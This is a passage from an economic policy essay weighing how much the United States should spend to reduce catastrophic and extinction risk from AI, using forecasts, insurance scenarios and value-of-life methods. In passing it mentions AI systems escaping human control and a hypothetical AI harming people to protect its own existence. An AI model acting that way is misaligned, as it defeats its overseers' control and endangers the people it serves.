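| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

More effective spending can lower the best share. If spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the share falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because less money is needed to achieve most of the reduction. The last row drops the selfish assumption by adding a future population as large as the present one and valuing each of those lives at twice the remaining life of an average American.

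### When the best budget is zero

People should spend nothing if even the first dollar does more good as consumption. In Jones's model this happens, approximately, when:

**ξ · T · WTP < 1**

The main scenario gives 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, far above the cutoff. If money could remove only 10% of the risk instead of 50%, the product would fall to 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the spending were a fifth as effective, or if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. Even a large risk wouldn't justify spending if money couldn't reduce it.

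Because all these inputs are uncertain, Jones solved the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from its range with every value equally likely. He repeated the exercise with one future generation included, and again with an initial risk of anywhere up to 10%:

| | Main ranges | One future generation | Risk of up to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
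| Runs with a share of at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs with a share of zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most cases comes from the 65.1% figure. The 8.1% figure is harder to use because it averages the budgets people would choose if they knew how dangerous AI was and how well safety spending worked. A real government has to pick one budget without knowing either.

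### A problem with the units

In the main scenario, spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each American, while a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. On these numbers the spending costs more than it is worth, yet the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP. Jones says removing *all* of the removable risk would be worth 60% of a year's GDP, so the budget is more than two and a half times that value.

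The conflict seems to come from the units. Jones sets income equal to 1. That 1 stands for one year's consumption when he values a life at 180, but for all T years' income when he calculates how much the spending reduces the risk, because there he treats a year's GDP as 1/T. As a result, he counts a 15.8% budget as a sacrifice of 15.8% of one year's consumption, but calculates its effect on the risk as if that share were spent in each of ten years.

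If the cost also covers all ten years, T drops out of the condition for zero spending, which becomes roughly ξ · WTP < 1. In the main scenario, ξ · WTP is now 0.3. Solving the corrected model exactly, the first dollar spent on safety is worth about 42 cents to Americans, so the best budget is zero. That dollar is worth 85 cents if the initial risk is 2%, or 98 cents if spending a year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk. Of the twelve scenarios in Jones's table, only the one that counts a future generation clearly justifies spending. Its first dollar is worth $1.27, and the best share of income to spend is 2.7% a year. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, the best budget is zero in about five runs in six on the main parameter ranges, and in about half when the risk can be as high as 10%.

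The break-even formula from earlier leads to the same conclusion. At a VSL of $13 million and without discounting, spending $100 billion must lower the probability of extinction by 0.0023 percentage points to break even. On Jones's main curve, it would lower the probability by about 0.0011 percentage points. In his August slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward" to justify, but on his main inputs it would achieve only about half the required reduction.

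With Jones's other inputs unchanged, the corrected model justifies some spending once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%, so it does not support the view that AI risk is too speculative to spend money on. At 5%, the lower of the survey medians, the best level of spending is about 8.3% of GDP a year for ten years, or well over $2 trillion a year. Informed people's estimates of the risk can therefore imply spending anywhere from nothing to more than twice the Covid loss each year for a decade.

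### How much safety does a dollar buy?

Even with consistent units, the result depends on a curve that Jones chose by hand. He gives no evidence that half of the risk is removable, or that spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable risk. It is hard to see how anyone could get such evidence, since nobody has spent anything close to a year's GDP on AI safety and we can't observe how much a given grant reduced the probability of extinction.

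Running the model 10 million times doesn't solve this, because it only shows what follows from the chosen ranges, which are guesses too. The range for ξ averages about 50%, so the typical run assumes fairly effective spending. A skeptic who thought 1% was as likely as 50% would get many more runs in which the best amount to spend is zero. Jones also draws each input separately, but the inputs may be related. If powerful AI systems turn out to be very hard to control, the risk will be high and the money will do little, so multiplying a high risk by an average effectiveness would overstate the benefit. On the other hand, the range for the initial risk, 0 to 2%, lies entirely below the survey medians, which lowers the estimated benefit of spending.

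The shape of the curve matters most for the budgets that governments might actually consider. An exponential curve calibrated on a whole year's GDP makes the first billion dollars only slightly more productive than the hundredth. Real research fields may not work like that, because the first few hundred good researchers can take the most promising problems. Elsewhere in the paper Jones uses a simpler assumption, that each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its current level. This gives him a quick estimate, before he introduces the curve:

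**s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%**

The three numbers are the effect of a 1% increase in spending, the risk, and the value of a life in years of consumption. The estimate has the same problem with units. Dividing it by ten years reduces it to about 0.18% of GDP, or $56 billion a year. But under this assumption the best budget is never zero, because a 1% increase costs very little when the budget is small.

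The two assumptions give very different values for the same spending. Suppose the United States doubles safety spending from $2 billion to $4 billion a year for ten years, at an added cost of $20 billion. If each 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%, this cuts a 1% risk by about 0.007 percentage points, which is worth roughly $160 billion to Americans. On the exponential curve, the same $20 billion is worth about $5 billion. Jones calls the first assumption plausible and uses the second for his main results, and there are no data showing which is more accurate.

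Later work has not closed the gap. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a single AI company that divides its computing power among paying customers, more capable models and safety research. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service during an 18-month sprint to very advanced AI. In return, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51% (a cut of about 32%) or, if the danger starts lower, from 25% to 14% (about 44%). Jones's main scenario has a cut of about 33%, from 1% to 0.67%, at a vastly greater cost. But Gan describes the paper's numbers as a scenario built from judgments about risk, not as estimates.

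*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) leaves out how effective spending would be. It finds that a planner acting for all of humanity would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to eliminate the danger, even at risk estimates near the bottom of the expert range. Like Jones's $100,000, this is the amount worth paying for certain safety, which is not available.

Spending could also make things worse. Under *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, an Effective Altruism Forum post discussing Jones's paper, a commenter asked how much risk reduction the model assumed per dollar. They noted that people in the field often accuse one another of increasing the danger, and feared that $100 billion a year might do net harm. Jones's model excludes this possibility because it assumes that risk only falls as spending rises. If some of the money did harm, the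 spending would be worth less than his model implies.

### Current spending

Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". At current GDP, his 1% is more than $310 billion a year. *Future-proofing*, a 2025 New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, compared a similar figure with the software engineer Stephen McAleese's estimate that the world spent a little over $100 million on reducing existential risk from AI in 2024. That was 0.03% of what Jones said could be justified.

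The estimate was probably low, and it is now badly out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient, the largest funder in the field, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Thirteen funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave a total of about $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals include some double counting, because a few funders give to each other, and several of the 2026 figures are targets.

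The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced AI models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. That $10 million is part of $55 million for AI research and measurement at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Other agencies also pay for some safety research. A bill in Congress would give CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center will eventually need about $100 million. Britain, with about an eighth of America's GDP, announced an additional £120 million ($161 million) for its AI Security Institute in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

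These figures leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety work, which may well be larger. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to such work over four years. But any total for the companies would be hard to interpret because, as Gan points out, safety research is difficult to tell apart from research that makes AI more capable.

Excluding the companies, Jones's 1% of GDP is about 170 times what the listed funders expect to give in 2026 and about 31,000 times CAISI's budget. The corrected model doesn't support a jump to $310 billion at a 1% risk. It is much less useful for deciding whether Congress should give CAISI $100 million a year, because that depends on the effect of the first dollars spent, and Jones calibrated his curve on trillions. Over ten years the center would cost $1 billion, which would break even if it lowered the probability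 of extinction by 1 in 4.4 million. On Jones's main curve, $1 billion lowers it by about 1 in 9 million, so the center would need to reduce risk only about twice as much per dollar as the average for a program tens of thousands of times its size.

Money may not be the main limit on the field's growth. Coefficient Giving says that its own staff time is the main obstacle to doing more, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. A government that tried to reach even $50 billion a year quickly would have to pay to train researchers and build computing facilities before it could pay for much research. Its early dollars might therefore buy less safety per year than the same dollars do now, while the field is still small enough for funders to choose projects one at a time.

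## What if the catastrophe is unlikely, or kills only part of the population?

Shulman and Thornley considered disasters that kill at least 5 billion people, and Jones considered extinction. Many people who find those outcomes far-fetched still think AI could contribute to a disaster as bad as a pandemic or a war. The benefit formula multiplies the cut in a disaster's probability by the share of the country's population that would die. Americans therefore gain as much from a 0.1-percentage-point cut in the chance of losing a tenth of the population as from a 0.01-percentage-point cut in the chance of extinction. A catastrophe that kills only part of the population can matter more than extinction if it is likely enough.

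This is what a 0.1pp cut is worth at $13 million per life, without discounting:

| Share of Americans killed | Deaths | Value of a 0.1pp cut | A cost it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 340 million | $4.4 trillion | 1% of GDP a year for ten years ($3.1 trillion) |
| 10% | 34 million | $442 billion | The $400 billion package |
| 1% | 3.4 million | $44 billion | The package's $10 billion for AI |
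| 0.1% | 340,000 | $4.4 billion | $100 million a year for CAISI for ten years ($1 billion) |

If the disaster would kill 1% of Americans, the cut in risk is worth four times what the AI program costs, but far less than the cost of the whole package. If it would kill 0.1%, the cut is worth less than the AI program costs, but much more than the cost of a larger budget for CAISI, the federal AI evaluation center. Covid-19 killed about 0.35% of Americans, which is between these two cases.

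A cut in risk that large may not be possible in the top row, because one group of skilled forecasters estimated the total risk of extinction from AI by 2050 at 0.03%.

### What the 2022 forecasts were worth

Those forecasters took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 people in 2022. Some were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were mostly experts on particular dangers. They spent four months estimating risks to humanity and trying to persuade one another. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?*, later turned the superforecasters' answers into dollars with Shulman and Thornley's method. The last two columns show the value of removing one hundredth of the superforecasters' risk:

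| AI outcome by 2050 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Value, US lives only | Value, all lives at the US figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills over 10% of humanity | 0.73% | 5% | $8.4 billion | $217 billion |
| Causes extinction | 0.03% | 1.1% | $3.4 billion | $89 billion |

The post's author had not checked the calculations, but the figures are easy to reproduce. If the United States has about 375 million people in 2050, a 0.73% chance of losing a tenth of them means roughly 270,000 expected deaths. Removing a hundredth of the risk would prevent 2,700 of these deaths, a benefit worth $19 billion at $7 million per life. Discounted at 3% a year over 28 years, that benefit is worth $8.4 billion.

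By the superforecasters' estimates, preventing the partial catastrophe is worth about two and a half times as much as preventing extinction, because the partial catastrophe is 24 times as likely and the author assumed it would be a tenth as deadly. The order is reversed under the domain experts' estimates, because they thought extinction was more than a fifth as likely as the broader catastrophe. By the same method, removing a hundredth of the risk they estimated is worth about $126 billion for extinction and $57 billion for the broader catastrophe.

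The two rows overlap, since extinction also kills more than 10% of humanity, so adding them would count extinction twice. If we value the superforecasters' 0.03% chance of extinction at full severity, and the other 0.70% at a tenth of that, removing a hundredth of the risk is worth about $11.5 billion. On these forecasts, a $10 billion AI program that achieved this would just pay for itself. The true value should be somewhat higher, because some disasters short of extinction would kill far more than a tenth of humanity.

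### How the forecasts have fared, and what forecasters think now

The tournament's participants also underestimated how fast AI would improve. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened on four tests of AI progress, and domain experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against a later 18 months of progress and found the same pattern, with superforecasters and the general public underestimating it most.

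The tournament gives only weak evidence that the superforecasters' risk estimates were also too low. Someone can underestimate how quickly AI improves and still be right that it won't kill a tenth of humanity. Across all 38 questions with known answers, which also covered climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with how dangerous they thought the century would be.

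Speed does affect what experts now believe about the danger, though. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), researchers surveyed a standing panel of AI experts in May and June. They asked about the chance that AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years, under two assumptions about progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. These are the median experts' answers:

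| Progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Without either assumption, the experts' estimates are 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The 2% is lower than the 5% that domain experts gave in 2022, but the panels have different members, so this doesn't show that experts have become less worried. At 2%, removing a hundredth of the risk is worth about $26 billion to the United States by the forum post's calculation. For a reader who expects rapid progress, 5% is more appropriate, and the value rises to about $65 billion.

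Smaller disasters are much more likely. The median expert on the panel gave a 62% chance that, by 2050, AI causes an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both thought the most likely causes were errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks. These high probabilities do little to justify a large program, because the losses are comparatively small. To break even, a $10 billion program would have to cut the probability of a $100 billion event by 10 percentage points. At $13 million per death, 50 deaths are a loss of $650 million, so preventing a disaster of that size could never recoup $10 billion. The event is 31 times as likely as the catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but a $100 billion loss is less than 1/4,000 of the loss from 34 million American deaths.

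Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report probabilities that look far more alarming. They surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 and let them see one another's reasoning between rounds. For 18 of 24 types of AI risk, the experts on average gave at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if governments and companies added no new safeguards. For dangerous AI capabilities, such as deception and cyber-offense, the average estimate was 21.5%.

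Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. Here an outcome was catastrophic if, for example, it killed over 1 million people or caused over $100 billion in financial losses, while the 2022 tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Even the two examples are far apart, since a million American deaths valued at $13 million each would be a loss of $13 trillion, 130 times the financial threshold. These percentages don't belong in the extinction row because they include outcomes far less severe than extinction.

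Unusually, the same survey includes estimates of how much safeguards would help. The experts thought "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about 10 percentage points, to 12%. If the catastrophe were a million deaths spread evenly across the world, that cut would prevent about 4,100 expected American deaths, worth $54 billion. If it were a $100 billion financial loss, the cut would be worth at most $10 billion. As Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, their brief description of the measures let different experts imagine different policies, so no one can say what the reduction would cost.

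The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that skeptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, while a concerned group put it at 20%. Neither group moved much after discussing the risk with each other. Participants expected one of the most informative near-term developments they could identify to narrow the gap by only about 1 percentage point.

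### When Americans bear more or less than their share

All these conversions assume that Americans die at the same rate as everyone else. A global catastrophe might come close to that, but a regional disaster would not. If a disaster kills a million people spread evenly worldwide, about 41,000 of them are Americans, and a US-only analysis values their deaths at $540 billion. The figure rises to $13 trillion if all the victims are American and falls to zero if none are. An attack on American infrastructure, or a pathogen released and contained in an American city, could put nearly all the deaths in the United States. A safeguard against such attacks may pass the US-only test while doing little for other countries, whose governments would then have little reason to share the cost.

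Partial catastrophes also bring losses that the VSL omits. Survivors lose output, property and health, whereas extinction leaves nobody to bear such losses. An analyst should add these losses to the value of the lives lost. They can be large even when few people die. In one official American scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants causes more than $240 billion in losses, equivalent to 18,000 statistical lives.

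Shulman and Thornley use Covid-19 to defend the pandemic part of their package without relying on the risk of extinction. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year. Pandemics this bad have struck about once a century, which puts the yearly risk at around 1%, so safeguards would have to remove a fifth of it. The pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year, so the benefit would exceed the cost by only about 7%.

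The margin is probably wider than that. Cutler and Summers made their estimate in October 2020, when the projected toll was 625,000 American deaths, and the confirmed total has since passed 1.2 million. Even at $13 million each, 625,000 deaths account for only $8.1 trillion of the $16 trillion. The other $7.9 trillion must be lost output, lasting illness and other harm. Adding that to 1.2 million deaths at $13 million each gives about $23.5 trillion, and the 0.2pp cut would then be worth $47 billion a year.

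The argument is persuasive because it starts from a disaster that has happened. An AI version can use Covid to estimate the size of the loss but not its frequency, since AI has never caused a disaster on that scale. Spending $1 billion a year on AI safeguards would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of a $16 trillion disaster by about 0.006 percentage points, or 1 in 16,000. Whether safeguards would achieve that is still a judgment, but it concerns a kind of loss that people have lived through. AI could also cause a pandemic, by helping someone engineer a pathogen. Vaccines and early-warning systems would limit the damage from any pandemic, whether or not AI had played a part, so some of the best protection against an AI disaster may already pass a cost-benefit test without counting the risk from AI.

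### Pricing disasters that have not happened

Insurers also lack historical data on terrorism, but the US government requires them to estimate losses from it anyway. In August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the government do something similar for AI.

Their model is the "data call" of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program. Congress set up the program after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to share extreme losses between insurers and the government. Each year the Treasury Department writes one detailed scenario for an attack, and insurers estimate how much they and the government would each have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond.

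In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel into data centers in Virginia while others attack a large cloud-computing provider with malware. The instructions specify the coordinates of the crash and how quickly the cloud service recovers. Recamara (2026), in *TRIA has never paid a claim*, reports that the Treasury's modeled attack on Virginia data centers causes $14.6 billion in insured losses, 88% of them in a type of coverage the program was not designed to handle. A main purpose of the exercise is to find such gaps before an attack.

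The terrorism program costs $4 million to $7 million a year. If an AI version cost $7 million a year for ten years, and the disaster would kill 0.1% of Americans, the program would break even if it lowered the probability of the disaster by about 1 in 63,000. It would do so only if someone acted on its results.

Carpenter and his co-authors consider the objection that AI disasters may be too varied or too large for this method, since one failure could set off others, perhaps across the world. They reply that many AI disasters would end in events that insurers already model, such as a cyberattack or the release of a biological weapon, whatever part AI played. This reply is convincing for misuse by people, but it helps less with AI systems that escape human control, because nobody knows what the end state would look like. They also argue that the exercise would not spread panic, because underwriters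 would give little weight to the least plausible scenarios.

But the data call asks how much a given attack would cost, not how likely it is. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, want underwriters to estimate both. They borrow a standard insurance model in which total losses over a period are the sum of the losses from each event:

**X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)**

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the cost of one event. The average yearly loss is the yearly frequency multiplied by the average cost, so a $2 trillion disaster that strikes once in 200 years costs $10 billion a year. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. An estimate based only on past events leaves out the other two groups. Writing a scenario moves an event from the third group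 to the second, and underwriters can then price it. Carpenter and colleagues recommend keeping the writers and the underwriters independent, so that whoever invents a vivid disaster doesn't also decide how likely it is.

Before using insurers' totals in a cost-benefit analysis, an analyst would still have to count every death at the full VSL and add uninsured damage. Insurers count claims, so a death that leads to a small claim, or none, adds little or nothing to their totals. For example, in a scenario where a radioactive car bomb explodes in Atlanta, the 2024 instructions let insurers limit workers' compensation losses to medical expenses.

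The method also becomes less useful toward the top of the severity table. Trout (2024), who proposes that the government insure AI developers against disasters and charge them according to risk, concedes that the financial case for this fails for existential risks, because no government would be left to pay. For smaller disasters, the problem is missing data. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that insurers don't have the data they need to set prices, such as how often AI systems fail and how much those failures cost. It recommends a federal database of AI incidents as the cheapest remedy. The database would improve estimates of common failures but reveal little about a disaster that kills millions.

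### The case against the probabilities

Skeptics doubt that the probabilities mean anything. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks people who respond to a hopelessly complicated question by making up a number. *Dark Speculation* argues the point more formally. Drug regulators know what liver damage looks like and only have to estimate how often a drug causes it. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI, and a probability loses much of its meaning when the set of possible events is unknown.

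An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI*, adds that good forecasters start from how often similar things have happened, and human extinction has never happened. It also argues that forecasts more than about five years ahead are of little use in policy because their accuracy is too hard to judge. The tournament's results give skeptics some support. Individual forecasters, including the superforecasters, could not beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

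The economist Gans doubts that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it saw them as a threat to its existence. He points out that AI's value is the reason people are not slowing it down, and that they would have no reason to threaten something so useful. He thinks the dangers that deserve attention come earlier, when malicious people can use AI to do harm. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* (2025) takes the existential threat more seriously but still argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks.

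Unreliable probabilities are more dangerous when the dollar figures are this large. Extinction would be so costly that a $10 billion program breaks even if it lowers the risk by 1 in 442,000. No forecaster can tell an effect of that size from one a hundred times smaller. An official who accepted such estimates uncritically could justify almost any project that someone claimed would reduce the risk of extinction.

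This last argument is a good reason to distrust a verdict that rests on extinction alone, but it has less force against the smaller disasters in the table. To justify its cost against a disaster that kills as many Americans as Covid did, the $10 billion program has to lower the probability by about 1 in 1,600. That is a much harder test, and a skeptical official could question it with evidence from real pandemics and cyberattacks. Gans's argument also does not weaken the case for guarding against misuse. On superintelligence, his argument assumes that an AI system would be safe from being retired as long as AI in general was useful, yet companies already retire valuable models when they have better ones.

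The zero base rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody could have observed an extinction and lived to record it, and past centuries had no advanced AI. The post partly grants this when it says that we can learn only so much from the past. Not knowing the probability is also not a reason to do nothing. An official who refuses to name a probability and rejects a safeguard has still acted as if the risk were below a level that can be calculated.

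### Where the verdict flips

The table gives the probability of catastrophe at which a program's domestic benefits equal its cost, valuing each life at $13 million and without discounting. Below that probability, the program fails the US-only test. The break-even probability depends on what share of the risk the program removes. The larger program costs $300 billion, about 1% of one year's GDP.

| Share of Americans killed | $10 billion, removes 1/100 of the risk | $10 billion, removes 1/10 | $300 billion, removes 1/100 | $300 billion, removes 1/10 |
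|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.023% | 0.0023% | 0.68% | 0.068% |
| 10% | 0.23% | 0.023% | 6.8% | 0.68% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 0.23% | 68% | 6.8% |

If each program removes a hundredth of an extinction risk, the $10 billion program passes the cost-benefit test when that risk is above about 0.02%, and the $300 billion program passes when it is above about 0.7%. The smaller program passes on most of the forecasts in this section. The superforecasters' 0.03% for extinction is barely above its threshold. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, the smaller program's threshold is 0.23%. The superforecasters' 0.73% is three times that, and the 2026 panel's 2% is almost nine times.

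The $300 billion program has a much weaker case. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would fail the cost-benefit test at the panel's 2% estimate, and even at the 5% estimate for rapid progress, unless the catastrophe killed well over a tenth of Americans. If it removed a tenth of the risk, it would pass at 2%, with a benefit-cost ratio of about 3 to 1. It should remove more of the risk than the $10 billion program, but it would have to remove 30 times as much to be equally good value.

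Discounting raises all these thresholds. For a catastrophe in 2050, a 3% rate roughly doubles them and a 7% rate multiplies them by five. At 7%, the $10 billion program would fail the cost-benefit test using the superforecasters' risk estimate of 0.73% but pass using the panel's 2%. The forecasts also cover the whole period to 2050, and a ten-year program might reduce the risk in only part of it, so it would be harder to cut the total risk by a hundredth.

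The skeptics' estimate of a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 is well above the threshold for the smaller program, if the catastrophe would kill everyone. Removing a hundredth of that risk is worth $53 billion to Americans before discounting, or about $12 billion if the catastrophe is 50 years away and the discount rate is 3%. At a 7% rate it is worth less than $2 billion, and the program fails the cost-benefit test. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 in 100,000, and expects no lesser disaster, should reject both programs even if each removed a tenth of the risk.

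## Can the value of a statistical life be applied to extinction?

Every US-only calculation so far values preventing extinction by adding up individual deaths, using a VSL that comes from people who face small risks. This works for small cuts in extinction risk, but it overstates the value of large ones, because people can't pay more than they have. The US government also seems to spend much less per life on asteroid defense than the VSL would justify, which may mean that Americans value preventing extinction at less than the VSL times the number of Americans who would die.

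### Small risks and large ones

The studies behind the VSL often measure what people would pay to lower their risk of dying this year by about 1 in 10,000, as Shulman and Thornley note. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* gives the same figure as an example of how much a typical policy lowers one person's risk. Cutting the risk of extinction over ten years by 0.1 percentage points lowers it by 0.01 points a year, which is also 1 in 10,000. At $13 million per life, that reduction is worth $1,300 a year to each American, about 1.5% of GDP per head, which people could afford.

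Multiplying the VSL by the whole population gives totals that look absurd. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, calculate that all American lives are worth about $3,000 trillion at the VSL, while US GDP over the next 40 years has a present value of roughly $800 trillion. But a policy that cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth only a thousandth of that total, about $3 trillion, which the country could pay over a decade.

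Removing a risk as large as 10% is different, because at $13 million per life it would be worth $1.3 million to each American. Martin and Pindyck put an average American's lifetime consumption at about $1.6 million, so people would have to give up four-fifths of it. Hardly anyone could pay $13 million to escape certain death. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2018 study by Hugonnier and colleagues, who used data on health and insurance spending to estimate a value of a statistical life of $8.4 million but a willingness to pay of only $447,000 to avoid certain death.

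Researchers faced the same problem during the Covid-19 pandemic, when policies could change a person's risk of death by nearly 1 in 100 in a year. *Physical distancing versus testing with self-isolation for controlling an emerging epidemic* adjusts the VSL for changes that large. *The benefits of coronavirus suppression* acknowledges a case for lowering the VSL but uses the standard $11.3 million because researchers don't agree on the right adjustment.

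Many AI safeguards would change the risk by much less than 1 in 10,000. The $10 billion program breaks even if it reduces the risk by 1 in 442,000, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. Scaling the VSL down to smaller risks is safer than scaling it up to larger ones, where people can run out of money, but people are not consistent about tiny risks. In a 1998 experiment described in *Risk Aversion and Catastrophic Risks* (2016), researchers offered people $220,000 to swallow one of a billion pills, one of which was deadly. About half refused, as if they valued their lives at more than $220 trillion. Richard Posner guessed the opposite, that people might want no compensation at all for a truly minuscule risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about fears that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, rejects Posner's adjustment because a life doesn't change in value with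 the probability of losing it. A constant value is the better rule for a government, which would otherwise value the same number of expected deaths differently depending on how thinly it spread the risk.

### What people would pay to remove a large risk

Martin and Pindyck avoid the problem with large risks by working with utility instead of multiplying dollar values. They treat dying as equivalent to a permanent drop in consumption, and choose the size of the drop so that the model matches the VSL for small risks. Studies put the VSL at 3 to 10 times lifetime consumption, and Martin and Pindyck use 7. With moderate risk aversion, this makes dying as bad as losing 88% of one's consumption for life.

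They also derive a formula for the cut in everyone's consumption that would be as bad as an event that kills a fraction p of the population. For a person who doesn't know who will die, this is also the largest share of lifetime consumption, w, worth giving up to remove a risk p:

**w = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 7p)**

When p is tiny, w is almost exactly 7p, the same as multiplying by the VSL. As p grows, w falls behind, because someone who has already given up a third of their consumption misses the next dollar more. The formula gives these results:

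| Risk of death removed | Share of lifetime consumption, multiplying by the VSL | Share using the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 35% | 26% |
| 10% | 70% | 41% |
| 100% | 700% | 88% |

Multiplying by the VSL is therefore accurate for a 0.1 percentage point cut in risk, even if all the danger falls in a single year. It overstates the value of removing a 1% risk by about 7%, and of removing a 10% risk by about 70%. The exact numbers depend on risk aversion. At a higher level of risk aversion that Martin and Pindyck also try, removing a 10% risk is worth 31% of consumption.

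A government can make the same mistake in small steps. Suppose it considers 100 safeguards that each cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Each might pass a cost-benefit test at the full VSL, but together they would remove a 10% risk, and the country might not be able to afford them all. Martin and Pindyck (2015) had already shown in *Averting catastrophes* that simple cost-benefit analysis breaks down when several large catastrophes threaten at once, and that a society shouldn't necessarily prevent every disaster that looks worth preventing on its own.

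Utility-based methods can still justify very large sums. Martin and Pindyck (2020) consider pandemics that strike about once in 50 years and kill 4% of the population on average. Each person's risk of dying in one is about 8 in 10,000 a year, close to the risk added by an AI system with a 1% chance of killing everyone within ten years. They find that people would give up around 10% of consumption every year to end the threat of such pandemics. About 40% of that willingness to pay comes from the separate danger of deep recessions, since a pandemic is worse for people who may also become poorer. Martin and Pindyck accept that the VSL overstates what a society would pay when many lives are at stake. But even when they value a life at only two or three times lifetime consumption, they find that Americans would pay at least $0.5 trillion a year at 2018 levels of consumption.

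In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner compare two futures in which AI makes consumption grow by 30% a year. One is safe, and the other starts with a 10% chance of immediate extinction. They calculate that a planner acting for humanity would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to be sure of the safe one. This is more than twice the 41% from Martin and Pindyck's formula.

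Two assumptions explain most of the gap. The first is growth of 30% a year, which makes the future far more valuable, so extinction destroys more. The second is the level of consumption at which life stops being worth living. The published figures imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so life would be worth living on little more than a dollar a year. If we raise the level to a dollar a day and assume ordinary growth of 1.75%, the planner would give up 42% to remove a 10% risk and about 5% to remove a 1% risk. These figures are close to Martin and Pindyck's 41% and 6.5%, but partly by luck, because the two models assume different degrees of risk aversion.

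A more risk-averse planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* would give up nearly all consumption, because extra income adds little to the well-being of people who are already rich. For the same reason, the planner in the paper's main scenario would accept at most a 0.28% immediate risk of extinction in exchange for 30% growth.

### What asteroid spending implies

Instead of asking what people should pay to prevent extinction, Chevalier looks at what the United States has paid. An asteroid could kill everyone, and NASA has a program to stop one. Chevalier's calculation has four steps:

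1. An asteroid that could bring down civilization strikes about once in 700,000 years. One that could cause mass casualties locally strikes about once in 20,000 years, with a 2% chance of hitting the United States, which covers 2% of the Earth's surface. Together they give a risk of 2.4 in a million per year.
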